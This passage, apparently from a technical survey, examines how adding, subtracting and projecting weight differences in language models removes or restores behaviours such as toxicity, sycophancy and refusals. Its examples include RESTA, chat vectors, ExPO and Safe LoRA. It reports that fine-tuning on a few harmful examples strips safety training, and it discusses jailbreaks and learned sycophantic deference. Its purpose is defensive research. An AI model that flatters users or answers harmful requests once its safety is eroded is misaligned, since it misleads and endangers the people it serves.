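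With λ = 1, five skills dropped to a success rate of 15% or less, while the robot's other skills kept on average 58% of their original success rate. Two more skills disappeared, but so did nearly everything else the robot could do. Subtraction failed to remove the remaining three, two of which still succeeded in every trial.

The team then chose the best strength for each of the five suppressible skills and tested it from new starting positions. Each target skill failed in all 20 trials. The other nine skills kept 52% of their success on average, ranging from 78% for one edit to 4% for another, and each edit badly damaged at least one unrelated skill. The average cosine similarity between the task vectors did not explain these differences. Removing several skills at once did more damage. When the team subtracted two task vectors together at a reduced strength, the control skills' success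 rate fell to 10%, and with three or more the robot could do nothing.

### Removing too much

A task vector contains everything that fine-tuning changed, including changes that nobody wants to reverse. Agarwal and Choudhury (2026) encountered this problem in *Geometry of Values* when they tried to reverse a moral preference. They trained Llama 3.2 models with 1 and 3 billion weights on dilemmas with two options, each favouring a different value, such as honesty or justice. Before training, the models mostly picked whichever option came first. Afterwards, they followed the trained preference more than 98% of the time.

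Agarwal and Choudhury subtracted the whole task vector from the base model to get a model with the opposite preference, but the resulting model gave invalid, garbled answers. According to them, fine-tuning had taught the model both to answer in the required format and to prefer one value, and the subtraction reversed both.

They therefore estimated the format part separately. They took two models with opposite preferences about a different pair of values and averaged their task vectors. In the average, the opposite preferences should cancel and the common part should remain. If m is this average and τ the task vector of the first model, the part of τ that does not lie along m is

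τ_pref = τ − am, where a = (τ · m) / (m · m)

Suppose a model has three weights, all 0 in the base model. The first controls the answer format, the second the preference for honesty over justice, and the third the preference for justice over autonomy. The two models with opposite preferences between justice and autonomy have task vectors (4, 0, 2) and (4, 0, −2), so their mean m is (4, 0, 0). The honesty model has τ = (4, 1, 0), which equals am + τ_pref with a = 1 and τ_pref = (0, 1, 0). Subtracting all of τ from the base model gives (−4, −1, 0), which reverses the format as well as the preference. Adding m and subtracting only τ_pref gives (4, −1, 0), which keeps the right format and prefers justice over honesty.

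This worked well in the real models. For two of the three value pairs, the edited 3-billion-weight models reached at least 98% of the accuracy of models fine-tuned on the reversed preference. For the third, the figure fell to 85% in Hindi, one of the five test languages. The smaller model reached at least 93% for one pair and 80% for the others. Guessing between two options already gives about half of the fine-tuned accuracy, so these percentages make the results look stronger than they are. The method also adds the format part back at a strength chosen on development data, so subtraction alone doesn't account for the result.

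The preference vectors did not combine as they would if values lay on a linear scale. Agarwal and Choudhury combined the vectors for pairs of preferences, such as honesty over justice and justice over autonomy, to produce the preference each pair implies, in this case honesty over autonomy. The results were close to random. A vector can therefore reverse the preference it came from even when combining it with another vector does not reliably produce the preference the two imply.

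*Decomposing Task Vectors for Refined Model Editing* (2025) applies a similar idea to toxicity. The method removes the components that the toxic task vector shares with other task vectors and subtracts only what is left. With more task vectors for finding the shared components, accuracy on control tasks declined more slowly as λ grew.

### Training towards a behaviour and its opposite

Another way to cancel the shared changes is to train one copy of a model towards a behaviour and a second copy towards its opposite, then subtract:

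w = θ₊ − θ₋

The starting weights cancel, and so does any change common to both runs. In the three-weight example, (4, 0, 2) minus (4, 0, −2) is (0, 0, 4), which contains only the preference. Adding a multiple of w to a model should strengthen the behaviour, and subtracting the same multiple should weaken it.

Some researchers call this method *contrastive weight steering*. They generated the training data with the model itself, which answered simple questions under an instruction to show a trait, such as sycophancy, and again under an instruction to show the opposite. They then trained one LoRA copy on each set of answers, leaving out the instructions so that the trait had to go into the weights. They compared the result with *activation steering*, which adds a vector to the model's internal activations while it runs and doesn't change the weights.

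They tested sycophancy with questions that differed more from the training questions than those in earlier work on activation steering did. Activation steering was surprisingly weak on these questions. Weight steering worked better, especially at changing the content of answers and not only their tone. In a second test, they trained a model on greatest common divisor problems in which the user always suggested the right answer, then evaluated it with users who were always wrong. Weight steering was again better at reducing the model's learned deference.

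For misalignment, the team steered models towards an "evil" persona and gave them multiple-choice questions with ethical and unethical options. Weight steering carried over better to direct answers. When the models reasoned before answering, the results depended heavily on the exact format, and activation steering more often produced a final answer that didn't match the reasoning.

The refusal experiment began with training a model never to refuse school mathematics problems. The goal was then to make it refuse harmful requests written as mathematics problems, using only a narrow set of blatantly harmful questions. Weight steering achieved this, but activation steering with the same data did not. Mixing refusal examples into the mathematics training also worked surprisingly well.

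The team notes that the tasks were simple and controlled, that the main comparison used one kind of activation steering, and that the tests for side effects were narrow multiple-choice questions. They also note that steering might remove only the kinds of misalignment that people can recognize and miss subtler ones. The team also used such directions as detectors by comparing them with the weight changes from other fine-tuning runs.

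#### Preference vectors

Liang, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors*, built the opposing models with DPO. They trained one model to prefer the more helpful of two answers, then swapped the labels and trained another to prefer the less helpful one. They did the same for harmlessness. The difference in weights between each pair of models is a *preference vector*, which they add to a model at an adjustable strength.

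If swapping the labels produced an exact mirror image of the original change, the cosine similarity between the two task vectors would be −1 and the second model would be unnecessary. Across three models, the cosines ranged from −0.47 to −0.71. For two vectors of equal length with cosine c, the part they share is √((1 + c)/2) times as long as either vector, or 38% as long at −0.71 and 52% at −0.47. A large part of each task vector therefore does not depend on which answer the labels favoured, and ordinary negation would reverse that part along with the preference.

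Applying preference vectors also gave better scores than applying the task vectors of the positively trained models alone. For an 8-billion-weight Llama model, the harmlessness score rose from 1.27 with the task vector to 3.25 with the preference vector, and the helpfulness score rose from 1.45 to 2.00. But the preference vector is the difference between two nearly opposite vectors, so it is longer than either of them, about 1.8 times as long if the two are equal in length. Liang and colleagues applied both kinds of vector at strength 1, so the larger change to the weights could explain some of the improvement.

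Subtracting opposite models can also remove the weight changes that training produces consistently. The team repeated the procedure with PPO, a reinforcement learning method that trains against a model of human preferences, and compared runs with different random seeds. The task vectors from PPO had cosines of 0.87 to 0.93 across seeds, but the preference vectors pointed in quite different directions, with cosines of only 0.26 for helpfulness and 0.21 for harmlessness. With DPO, both were above 0.99. Opposite PPO runs probably changed the weights in similar ways, so subtracting one from the other left mostly random variation.

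### From removal to responsibility

Researchers can use these results to argue that if subtracting a weight difference removes a behaviour, the difference contained it, and therefore the training stage that produced the difference caused the behaviour.

The first step is the easiest to test. If λ is large enough, negation destroys every skill, as it did in the robot study at λ = 1.5. To show that negation removed a particular behaviour, a study therefore needs control tasks and a comparison with a random vector of the same size. In the robot study, a random change reduced success on the target skills by only 25%. This suggests that negation at moderate strength can remove a behaviour, although it often damages others.

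#### Undoing a change and suppressing its output

The second step fails for GPT-2. The original model's toxic texts, 4.8% of its output, came from pretraining. The task vector came from fine-tuning a copy of the model, so the original weights never contained that change, yet subtracting the vector from them made the original less toxic.

Subtracting a task vector can remove a behaviour without changing the weight that produces it. In a model with two weights, a and b, let the strength of a behaviour be a + b. Pretraining sets a to 1 and leaves b at 0. Fine-tuning a copy on more of the behaviour raises b to 1, so the task vector is (0, 1). Subtracting this vector from the fine-tuned copy gives (1, 0), which undoes the change fine-tuning made. Subtracting it from the pretrained model gives (1, −1), which reduces the behaviour's strength to 0. The edit only offsets the effect of a, which is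 still 1, so a little training that moved b back to 0 would restore the behaviour.

With Park and Cho's own method, removing a behaviour depends even less on the model's training history. The method records how fine-tuning changes the match between images and text labels in one model, then edits a different model to produce the opposite change. Across 240 combinations in which the two models came from different families, accuracy on the removed task fell from 61.0% to 25.8%. The edited models had never gone through the fine-tuning, and their weights shared no coordinates with the fine-tuned model's weights.

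One of Ilharco and colleagues' image results looks more like suppression than erasure. Subtracting the task vector for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, lowered the largest CLIP model's accuracy from 76.4% to 2.7%. A model that could no longer tell the digits apart would guess correctly about 10% of the time. The edited model did much worse than that, so it must still have used information about which digit it saw.

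Retraining can also test whether an edit removed a behaviour. If the model relearns the behaviour much faster than it first learned it, the edit probably left most of what the behaviour needs in place. Wang and colleagues tried this with one robot skill and describe the result as consistent with masking that training can quickly reverse. *Suppression or Deletion* (2026) proposes a test without retraining and applies it to 12 unlearning methods for image classifiers. The test restores a forgotten class's internal features in a middle layer and checks whether the model recognizes the class again. If it does, the forgetting counts as suppression under this test. But the test supplies the features from outside, so recovery shows that the later layers can still use them without showing whether the earlier layers still produce them.

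#### The vector and the stage

The third step needs the weight difference that the stage itself produced, but most of the vectors above come from runs that researchers designed to isolate a behaviour. If someone trains a sycophancy vector and uses it to make a finished model less sycophantic, the result shows that a change in that direction can control the behaviour. The vector would probably work whether the model had become sycophantic in pretraining, SFT or DPO, so the result can't show which stage was responsible.

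Subtracting the actual stage delta solves this problem but again removes too much, because a stage trains many things at once. The coefficient must also be 1, since only λ = 1 removes exactly what the stage added. At 0.5, half of the stage's change remains, and at 1.5 the edit adds a change in the opposite direction, which may suppress behaviour that the stage never produced. Tuning λ until a behaviour disappears is reasonable for making a safer model, but the result no longer shows the effect of removing the stage.

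Even an exact subtraction can be misleading, as in the u × g example, where removing either stage's delta removed the whole behaviour. A training run may also have produced a behaviour even if subtracting its delta fails to remove it. The robot, for example, had learned all ten skills in training, but subtracting the vectors for two of them changed nothing.

The best check is to compare the edited model with one that never had the training. Yang and Yeung (2026) did this with invented facts in *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*. They trained small language models (up to 1.7 billion weights) on two sets of facts together, one to forget and one to keep. They then repeated the training with only the facts to keep, which gave them a reference model. For negation, they trained a separate copy of the base model on only the facts to forget and subtracted its task vector from the model that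 had learned both sets.

They measured the distance from the reference as the divergence between the two models' word probabilities. The group of methods that included negation scored about 2 to 4, while methods that train the model away from the unwanted facts scored about 5 to 7. This measure used the phrasings from training, and Yang and Yeung show that it can favour models that still give the facts when the wording changes. On new phrasings, negation also did well at forgetting, but it damaged facts the model was supposed to keep. Negation therefore came closer than the methods that scored 5 to 7 to the effect of leaving out the data, but it did not reproduce that effect.

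The retrained reference model also varies from run to run. When Yang and Yeung repeated the retraining, chance differences changed the loss on individual facts by up to 0.93 in 90% of cases. An attribution based on one retrained model would need to allow for a similar spread. Their experiment also ended with the training run that taught the facts, so it doesn't test whether negation can predict the effect of leaving out a stage that other stages follow.

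## Adding a weight difference to restore safety or instruction following

Researchers also add weight differences, usually to give a model a behaviour that it has lost or never had. They often do this to restore safety, because fine-tuning tends to weaken it even when the new data contain nothing harmful. In one test, Llama-2-7B-Chat, which Meta trained to refuse dangerous requests, gave harmful answers to about 2% of the questions. Versions fine-tuned with LoRA on ordinary instructions, code or mathematics averaged 34%. Adding a *safety vector*, the weight difference between a more and a less safety-trained version of the same model, takes much less data and computing power than repeating the safety training.

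### RESTA

Bhardwaj, Anh and Poria (2024), in *Language Models are Homer Simpson!*, measured this loss of safety and proposed a repair called RESTA (Restoring Safety through Task Arithmetic). They assume that fine-tuning makes a useful change, δ_task, and also moves the model some distance λ against the safety vector, δ_safe:

θ_tuned = θ_chat + δ_task − λδ_safe

Adding γδ_safe leaves −(λ − γ)δ_safe, so the damage disappears if γ equals λ. Because λ is unknown, the team set γ to 0.5 for every model.

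The obvious way to get a safety vector is to subtract the weights before safety training from the weights after it. But developers usually train models to be helpful and harmless at the same time, so this difference would contain both. Bhardwaj and colleagues instead fine-tuned the chat model on 100 harmful questions with answers that complied, then subtracted this damaged copy from the original:

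δ_safe = θ_chat − θ_harmful

This is the task vector of the harmful training with its sign reversed, so adding it is a form of negation, applied to a model that has since had other fine-tuning. The vector records what the harmful training changed, which may differ from what Meta's safety training changed.

The team fine-tuned the chat model on five datasets (English, Chinese and Hindi instructions, code, and mathematics), and GPT-4 judged the answers to harmful questions. On three question sets not used to build the safety vector, RESTA cut the average rate of harmful answers from 18.6% to 5.1% after LoRA fine-tuning and from 9.2% to 1.5% after full fine-tuning. The 5.1% result includes a step called DARE, which sets a random 30% of the fine-tuning change to zero and scales up the rest. Without DARE, the rate was 6.2%. For full fine-tuning, some of the published averages don't match the individual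 scores. Averaging the individual scores gives a fall from 10.9% to 2.0%.

The 100 harmful questions came from the fourth question set, CatQA, which gave the vector an advantage there. The LoRA models still gave harmful answers to 13% of CatQA's 550 questions, about six times the original model's rate. The repair partly carried over to other languages. On a Vietnamese translation of CatQA, the LoRA models' rate fell from 54% to 27%, compared with 10% for the original chat model.

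Adding the weight difference slightly lowered scores on the fine-tuned tasks, by an average of 2.4% of their value for models fine-tuned with LoRA and 0.5% for models with full fine-tuning. The largest drop was in code, where the LoRA model solved 14.6% of the problems, down from 15.9%.

### Keeping only part of the safety vector

The cost can be much higher for other models. Zhou, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *LSSF*, applied RESTA to Llama 3.1 8B after fine-tuning it to sort questions from Yahoo Answers into ten topics. Its accuracy fell from 63% to 25%. They attribute such losses to changes in the safety vector that suppress general abilities, so their own method, LSSF, adds only part of the vector:

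1. Build a safety vector as in RESTA, but with 500 harmful examples.
2. Run the original safe model on 128 harmful questions with refusals, and record the outputs of each weight matrix.
3. Use singular value decomposition to find the main directions in which these outputs vary.
4. Keep only the part of the safety vector that lies along the strongest of these directions, and add it to the fine-tuned model.

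The method adds a multiple of UUᵀδ_safe, where the columns of the matrix U are the chosen directions and δ_safe is the safety vector. For example, if the only chosen direction is (1, 0), a column (3, 1) of the safety vector becomes (3, 0). The full method also gives extra weight to the strongest directions.

The number of directions the method keeps differs between matrices. Each direction has a share p of the total squared singular values and contributes −p log p to a sum called the entropy. The method adds directions, strongest first, until they account for a chosen fraction of this sum. If three directions have shares of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, their contributions are 0.25, 0.32 and 0.23. The first two make up 71% of the sum, so a threshold of 70% keeps two directions and a threshold of 90% keeps all three.

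Zhou and colleagues report these results for Llama 3.1 8B, with refusals measured on CatQA:

| Model | News topics: accuracy (%) | News topics: refusals (%) | Yahoo topics: accuracy (%) | Yahoo topics: refusals (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned only | 86 | 12 | 63 | 12 |
| With RESTA | 69 | 72 | 25 | 62 |
| With LSSF | 85 | 100 | 64 | 99 |

The comparison probably makes RESTA look worse than it is. Zhou and colleagues ran it at strength 1, twice the original setting. RESTA also did much better on Qwen2.5 7B, where it kept 92% accuracy on news topics and refused 92% of the harmful questions. The team also mixed harmful examples into the fine-tuning data, and took them from the same collection that supplied the examples for the safety vector. This should make the damage easier to reverse than damage from harmless data.

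The LSSF paper's explanation is that safety occupies a few directions, separate from those for general abilities. The paper's proof assumes much of this, because one of its premises is that the changes that suppress general abilities have no effect on safety.

Researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B to resist jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around safety training. Refusals of harmful requests rose from 87% to 98%, but the score for following exact instructions fell from 82 to 35. They then projected the weight change onto selected directions and added only that part to the original model. Refusals again reached 98%, and the instruction score stayed at 82. That part of the change was therefore enough to produce the safety gain, but testing whether the selected directions are specific to safety requires projecting the change onto other directions too.

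*EnchTable* (2025) also builds its safety vector from harmful fine-tuning. It describes plain task arithmetic as limited in stability and generalization, and constrains the harmful training to get a vector that interferes less with other tasks.

### The chat vector

A weight difference can also give a model abilities it never had. Huang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Chat Vector*, wanted an assistant that spoke Traditional Chinese. They continued the pretraining of the 13-billion-weight Llama 2 base model on 3.1 billion tokens of Chinese text. Then they added the *chat vector*, the difference between Meta's English chat model and its base model:

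θ_new = θ_Chinese + (θ_chat − θ_base)

For comparison, they fine-tuned the Chinese model on about 80,000 Chinese instructions and answers. GPT-4 rated the answers to 80 general questions from 0 to 10, and a second test measured unsafe replies to prompts of several kinds:

| Model | Answer quality | Unsafe replies, insults (%) | Unsafe replies, crime (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese pretraining, then fine-tuning | 6.13 | 66.0 | 37.5 |
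| Chinese pretraining, plus chat vector | 7.03 | 13.5 | 8.0 |
| Chinese pretraining, then fine-tuning, plus chat vector | 7.37 | 7.5 | 2.5 |
| Chat model, then Chinese pretraining and fine-tuning | 6.46 | 13.0 | 14.5 |

The last two models both combine Meta's chat training, Chinese pretraining and Chinese fine-tuning. Chinese training on top of the chat model seems to have damaged some of its chat ability, while adding the chat vector at the end avoided this. If each training run changed the weights in the same way regardless of its starting point, the two models would be identical.

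The method also worked with other models. A Korean version of Llama 2 scored 6.08 with the chat vector and 4.15 with ordinary fine-tuning. For a Chinese model based on Mistral, the team used Mistral's chat vector at half strength. They left out the layers that depend on the vocabulary, because the two models' vocabularies differ in size. The resulting model scored 7.77, compared with 7.34 for the developer's chat version.

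This transfer shows that a weight change learned at one point in training can still work after billions of tokens of further training. But each chat vector was added to a model descended from the same base model as the vector, so the result provides little evidence about transfer between unrelated models.

The chat vector also brought unwanted changes. When Huang and colleagues added it to another Chinese version of Llama, only 21% of the replies to safety prompts were in Chinese, and many of the rest were in English. At half strength, 99.9% were in Chinese, but answer quality fell from 7.07 to 4.61 and unsafe replies to the insult prompts rose from 2.5% to 47.5%. No single strength for the whole vector gave this model both the right language and the chat behaviour. Fine-tuning the model in Chinese first and then adding half the vector solved the problem.

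### Moving past an aligned checkpoint

RESTA and the chat vector both add a difference to a new model. ExPO, a method from Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Extrapolation Expedites Alignment*, adds it again to the model it came from. If θ₀ is the SFT checkpoint and θ₁ the model after preference training, then

θ₂ = θ₁ + α(θ₁ − θ₀)

If preference training moved a weight from 2.0 to 2.4, adding the difference again with α = 0.5 moves it to 2.6. This difference comes from the model's own training, so it is a stage delta if preference training was a single stage.

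The argument for ExPO uses a first-order approximation, which treats a small stretch of a curve as a straight line. Let Ω(θ) measure how well a model matches human preferences, and let Δθ be θ₁ − θ₀. Then

Ω(θ₁ + αΔθ) ≈ Ω(θ₁) + α∇Ω(θ₁) · Δθ

The model improves if the gradient ∇Ω(θ₁) has a positive component along Δθ, which means training stopped before the best point on this line. Zheng and colleagues think this is likely, because preference training usually keeps the model close to its SFT checkpoint and relies on a noisy signal.

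The approximation holds only for short steps. Suppose quality is −(w − 3)² for a single weight w, and preference training moves w from 0 to 2, raising quality from −9 to −1. ExPO with α = 0.5 then moves w to 3, where quality peaks at 0. With α = 1, w reaches 4 and quality falls back to −1, and any larger α makes the model worse than it was without ExPO.

Zheng and colleagues tested 12 public models, using a separate reward model to choose α between 0.1 and 0.5. All 12 improved on AlpacaEval 2, in which a judge model compares their answers with GPT-4's. Win rates rose by 0.9 to 10.1 percentage points, or by 0.3 to 4.5 points after correcting for the judge's bias toward long answers. InternLM2 20B had the largest raw gain but gained 2.4 points after the correction, so much of its improvement may have come from longer answers.

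More preference data did not always make the difference more useful. The team trained one SFT model with DPO on various amounts of the same data and compared the corrected win rates:

| DPO data used | Before ExPO (%) | After ExPO (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10.4 | 16.3 |
| 20% | 12.9 | 21.3 |
| 40% | 14.6 | 16.6 |
| 100% | 17.3 | 20.2 |

The preferred answers in the data were longer on average than the rejected ones. Zheng and colleagues suspect that the model trained on 40% of the data had learned to use length as a shortcut, because even a small α made its answers much longer. Adding a stage delta can thus strengthen a side effect of the data along with the behaviour the developers wanted. Training for more epochs or at a higher learning rate also reduced the benefit of ExPO.

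ExPO failed when the second model had not been made by preference-training the first. Extrapolating from a base model past its SFT version lowered the reward score, even though SFT had plainly taught that model to follow instructions. A failed extrapolation is therefore not evidence that a training stage contributed little. Extrapolating between two SFT models with different base models produced a model that broke down, and extrapolating between models trained separately from the same base brought no improvement. Zheng and colleagues suggest that when the models share a base, quality may peak somewhere between them, so extrapolating past the better one would lower it.

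#### Alignment vectors

Shahriar, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *Inference Time LLM Alignment in Single and Multidomain Preference Spectrum*, trained a Mistral chat model with DPO and called the resulting weight difference an *alignment vector*. They then added the vector to the original model, scaled by positive and negative values of λ. With a safety vector, the model gave the safe answer in a pair the higher probability 53% of the time at λ = 0 and 93% at λ = 1. But λ = 1 reproduces the DPO model, so these figures measure the effect of DPO training. At negative λ the scores were inconsistent and the model never became fully unsafe, so changing λ did not give reliable control over the full range from unsafe to safe.

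A vector trained to prefer expert medical answers was easier to reverse. At λ = −1.2, the model preferred to avoid the question in 84% of medical cases, 77% of financial cases and 74% of legal cases, although the training had used only medical questions. The name of a vector's training data can therefore be a poor guide to what the vector does.

The medical vector also worked on a safety-trained version of the same model. Raising λ from −1 to 1 increased the preference for expert medical answers by 81 percentage points, while the preference for safe answers varied by only 11 points, so the two behaviours were close to independent in this case.

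### What a successful addition proves

If adding a weight difference to a model produces a behaviour, the difference is sufficient for that behaviour in that model, but not necessarily in others. In the u × g example, adding the gate's change produces the behaviour only in a model that already has the ability. The chat vector similarly depended on the Chinese that the recipient model had already learned. A failed addition can therefore mean that the recipient lacks something else the behaviour requires.

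Showing that a stage's weight difference can produce a behaviour doesn't prove that the stage originally produced it, because many different changes can produce the same behaviour. RESTA restored refusals with a vector from a harmful training run that was never part of the chat model's history. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) instead proposes writing the original model's refusal direction, a pattern in its internal activity linked to refusing, into the fine-tuned weights.

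Even the chat vector, which comes from the chat model's actual training, shows only that the combined result of that training can work in another model. *Constitutional adapters* (2026) describes adding a safety vector as relocating alignment that a post-trained model already has. This describes the result fairly but does not explain how the first model acquired the alignment.

#### Erased or masked safety

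We also can't tell from a successful repair whether fine-tuning erased the original safety or only masked it. Suppose again that the strength of a behaviour, in this case refusal, is a + b, and that the safe model has (a, b) = (1, 0). Fine-tuning could erase the safety by moving a to 0, which gives (0, 0), or mask it by moving b to −1, which gives (1, −1). The strength is 0 either way. Adding the safety vector (1, 0) gives (1, 0) in the first case and (2, −1) in the second, so the strength is 1 in both.

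In this example, comparing the weights would distinguish the two cases, because the fine-tuning change is (−1, 0) in one and (0, −1) in the other. In a real model, researchers could measure how much of the fine-tuning change lies along the negative of the safety vector, as RESTA's equation assumes. But even a large overlap would not show how each part of the change affects the model's behaviour.

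#### Several stages in one difference

A chat-minus-base difference usually combines several training stages. Llama-2-chat, for example, went through SFT and then reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Huang and colleagues could not build a comparison model with the same RLHF because Meta had not released the data. Their results therefore don't show which of the two stages gave the chat vector its effect on safety.

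Researchers can't tell from the total weight difference alone which training stage produced a behaviour. For example, a total of (3, 1) could come from an SFT delta of (3, 0) and a later delta of (0, 1), or from an SFT delta of (1, 1) and a later delta of (2, 0). With the checkpoint from the end of SFT, they can compute each delta and add or scale it separately.

In *Synthesizing Instruction-Tuning Datasets with Contrastive Decoding*, Ichinose, Ma and colleagues (2026) used Olmo 3 checkpoints to compare two weight differences from the base model, one to the Instruct model's SFT checkpoint and the other to the final model. They fine-tuned the base model on four sets of generated answers and measured the cosine similarity of each resulting weight change with both differences. For each set, the two similarities differed by at most 0.0001, and the highest pair was 0.1493 and 0.1494.

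This suggests that the stages after SFT hardly changed the direction of the total difference. Yet Blank and colleagues found that the same Instruct model gave in to mistaken users far more often after DPO than after SFT. A stage can therefore change a behaviour greatly while adding very little to the chat vector.

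## Projecting weight changes, and whether a safety subspace exists

If a small part of a weight change can greatly alter a behaviour, it would help to separate that part from the rest. *Projection* means keeping or discarding only the part of a weight change that lies in a chosen set of directions.

Suppose a model has two weights and the direction (0.6, 0.8) controls refusals. Fine-tuning changes the weights by (2, 1). The dot product of the change and the direction is 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2, so the part along the direction is 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.2, 1.6). The remainder, (0.8, −0.6), is at right angles to the direction. A developer can keep either part. Projecting (1.2, 1.6) onto the direction again leaves it unchanged, which is the defining property of a projection.

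Several directions together span a *subspace*. A safety subspace would contain the weight changes that matter for safety and little else. It would help with attribution, because the part of each stage delta inside it would indicate how much that stage affected the model's safety.

### Safe LoRA

Hsu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Safe LoRA*, use projection to protect a safety-trained model when someone fine-tunes it with LoRA. The method needs no extra data or training. For each weight matrix that LoRA changes, it has four steps:

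1. Subtract the unaligned model's weights from the aligned model's weights, V = W_aligned − W_unaligned. By default these are the developer's chat and base models.
2. Compute C = VVᵀ/‖V‖, where ‖V‖ is the square root of the sum of V's squared entries.
3. Multiply the LoRA update ΔW by C, and calculate the cosine similarity between CΔW and ΔW.
4. If the similarity is below a threshold τ, replace ΔW with CΔW. Otherwise leave ΔW alone.

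A low similarity means that the update points away from the changes that alignment made, and Hsu and colleagues think this divergence is the root cause of the lost safety. The method projects only the layers whose similarity falls below a threshold, so that the model keeps what it learned. Projecting about 11% of the layers was enough for Llama-2-7B-Chat, while Llama-3-8B-Instruct needed up to 35%.

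The team fine-tuned Llama 2 on 100 harmful examples and then applied the method. GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of Llama 2's answers at 1.055 on a scale from 1 (safest) to 5, and their general quality at 6.34 out of 10. After fine-tuning on about 50,000 ordinary instructions, the scores were 1.05 and 6.35.

Hsu and colleagues also tried a different V, the chat model minus a copy fine-tuned on a few harmful examples, which is how RESTA builds its safety vector. The results were almost the same. The two weight differences may share a safety component, or the exact directions in V may matter less than the method assumes.

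#### Why C is not an exact projector

A projector multiplies the part of an update inside the subspace by 1 and the part outside it by 0. C instead multiplies the part along V's i-th singular direction by σᵢ²/‖V‖, where σᵢ is the singular value. For example, if V has rows (0.4, 0) and (0, 0.3), then ‖V‖ is 0.5 and C has rows (0.32, 0) and (0, 0.18), so C turns an update column (1, 1) into (0.32, 0.18). If V were ten times as large, C would turn the same column into (3.2, 1.8). An exact projector's output would not change, because scaling V leaves its directions the same.

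The exact projector is

P = V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ

For the V in this example, P is the identity matrix, so it leaves (1, 1) unchanged. P is the identity for every square V with full rank, because the columns of V span all directions. If a square V lacks full rank, VᵀV has no inverse and the formula doesn't apply. A useful projector therefore has to keep only V's strongest directions. If those directions are the columns of U, the projector is UUᵀ.

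Hsu and colleagues introduced C as a faster approximation to P. It takes 0.009 seconds to compute, compared with 2.2 seconds for P. In the test with 100 harmful examples, P gave a worse harmfulness score (1.18) and lower quality (5.96) than C. But the matrices they adapted in Llama 2 are square, so an exactly calculated P would have either changed nothing or been undefined. The effect they measured probably depended on rounding or on how the software handled the inverse.

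C can also make the update much smaller. Each multiplier σᵢ²/‖V‖ is at most ‖V‖, so wherever ‖V‖ is below 1, C shrinks every part of the update. If the update almost disappears, the layer returns to nearly its original aligned weights, which would make the model safer even if V's directions had nothing to do with safety. The similarity score would not detect this, because it is a cosine, which does not depend on length. One could test for this effect by shrinking the updates in the same layers by the same amount without changing their direction.

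### Shrinking the update gradually

*CSULoRA* (Marchenko Breneur, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) divides a layer's LoRA update into four blocks instead of making an all-or-nothing choice about whether to project the layer. A weight matrix turns an input vector into an output vector, so V has main input directions and main output directions. CSULoRA keeps enough of these to account for about 95% of V's *energy*, the sum of its squared entries. The four blocks are the parts of the update that lie in V's main input directions only, its main output directions only, both, or neither.

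The block inside both stays as it is. Each of the other three is multiplied by

γ = 1/(1 + λ), where λ = E_block/(E_both + 0.05 E_total)

Here E is the energy of a block or of the whole update. Suppose the block inside both has energy 20, the two mixed blocks have 10 each, and the block outside both has 60. The denominator is 20 + 5 = 25. Each mixed block then has λ = 0.4 and keeps 71% of its size, while the outside block has λ = 2.4 and keeps 29%. Since λ can't exceed 20, every block keeps at least about 5% of its size.

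To test this, the team fine-tuned two safety-trained models on 20,000 examples, of which 1,000 were harmful and the rest taught the models to follow exact instructions. Attack success is the share of harmful requests that the model answered without a recognizable refusal phrase:

| Method | Llama 3.2 3B: instruction score | Llama 3.2 3B: attack success (%) | Gemma 3 4B: instruction score | Gemma 3 4B: attack success (%) |
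|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 73.6 | 2.7 | 76.5 | 2.5 |
| LoRA | 83.0 | 60.6 | 84.4 | 48.9 |
| LoRA with Safe LoRA | 80.9 | 62.1 | 85.1 | 4.0 |
| LoRA with RESTA | 66.5 | 5.2 | 63.6 | 6.5 |
| LoRA with CSULoRA | 79.2 | 1.7 | 85.8 | 1.4 |

Safe LoRA worked well on Gemma but didn't make Llama any safer. Marchenko Breneur and colleagues used its default threshold of 0.5 for both models. A higher threshold might have helped with Llama, since Hsu and colleagues had to project very different shares of the layers in their two models. CSULoRA has no threshold to set, and it restored safety in both models. The comparison doesn't include random directions shrunk by the same amount, so it doesn't show that V's directions were the reason safety was restored.

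### Do helpful and harmful updates use different directions?

Both methods assume that V's main directions represent safety. For this to work, safety must occupy directions separate from other learning, or projection will remove useful changes and keep harmful ones. The directions must also stay the same across tasks, because both methods use the same V for every adapter.

Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, tested whether the directions are separate in five Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 7 billion weights. They fine-tuned each aligned model once on 20,000 mathematics problems and once on 4,000 harmful questions with compliant answers. They projected both updates onto the strongest directions of V, the aligned model's weights minus the base model's.

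For both harmful and helpful updates, the share of an update's energy inside the subspace grew in proportion to the number of directions, and random directions captured just as much. The share of a stage delta along V's main directions is therefore a poor measure of how that stage affected safety.

The strongest directions did have a larger effect on behaviour. These are the results of adding different parts of each update to the aligned model:

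| Part of the update added | Llama 3.2 1B: mathematics (%) | Llama 3.2 1B: harmfulness (1–5) | Llama 2 7B: mathematics (%) | Llama 2 7B: harmfulness (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | 2.80 | 20 | 1.74 |
| Strongest quarter of V's directions | 21 | 3.29 | 24 | 2.34 |
| Random quarter of V's directions | 16 | 3.11 | 23 | 1.91 |
| All | 36 | 4.07 | 30 | 3.41 |

Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that these directions amplify any kind of learning. The smaller model's results fit this well, but in Llama 2 7B the strongest directions seem to favour harm. They preserve 36% of the added harmfulness, compared with 10% for random directions, while the difference in mathematics is only one percentage point. Either way, the results count against Safe LoRA's rationale, because keeping the part of a harmful update that lies along the alignment directions preserved more of the harm than keeping a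 random part with the same energy.

They also fine-tuned models on a mix with 20% harmful data and removed the part of the update along V's strongest directions. Mathematics scores fell faster than when they removed random directions, and harmfulness fell at a similar rate, so removing these directions did not selectively reduce harmfulness.

#### Comparing the subspaces

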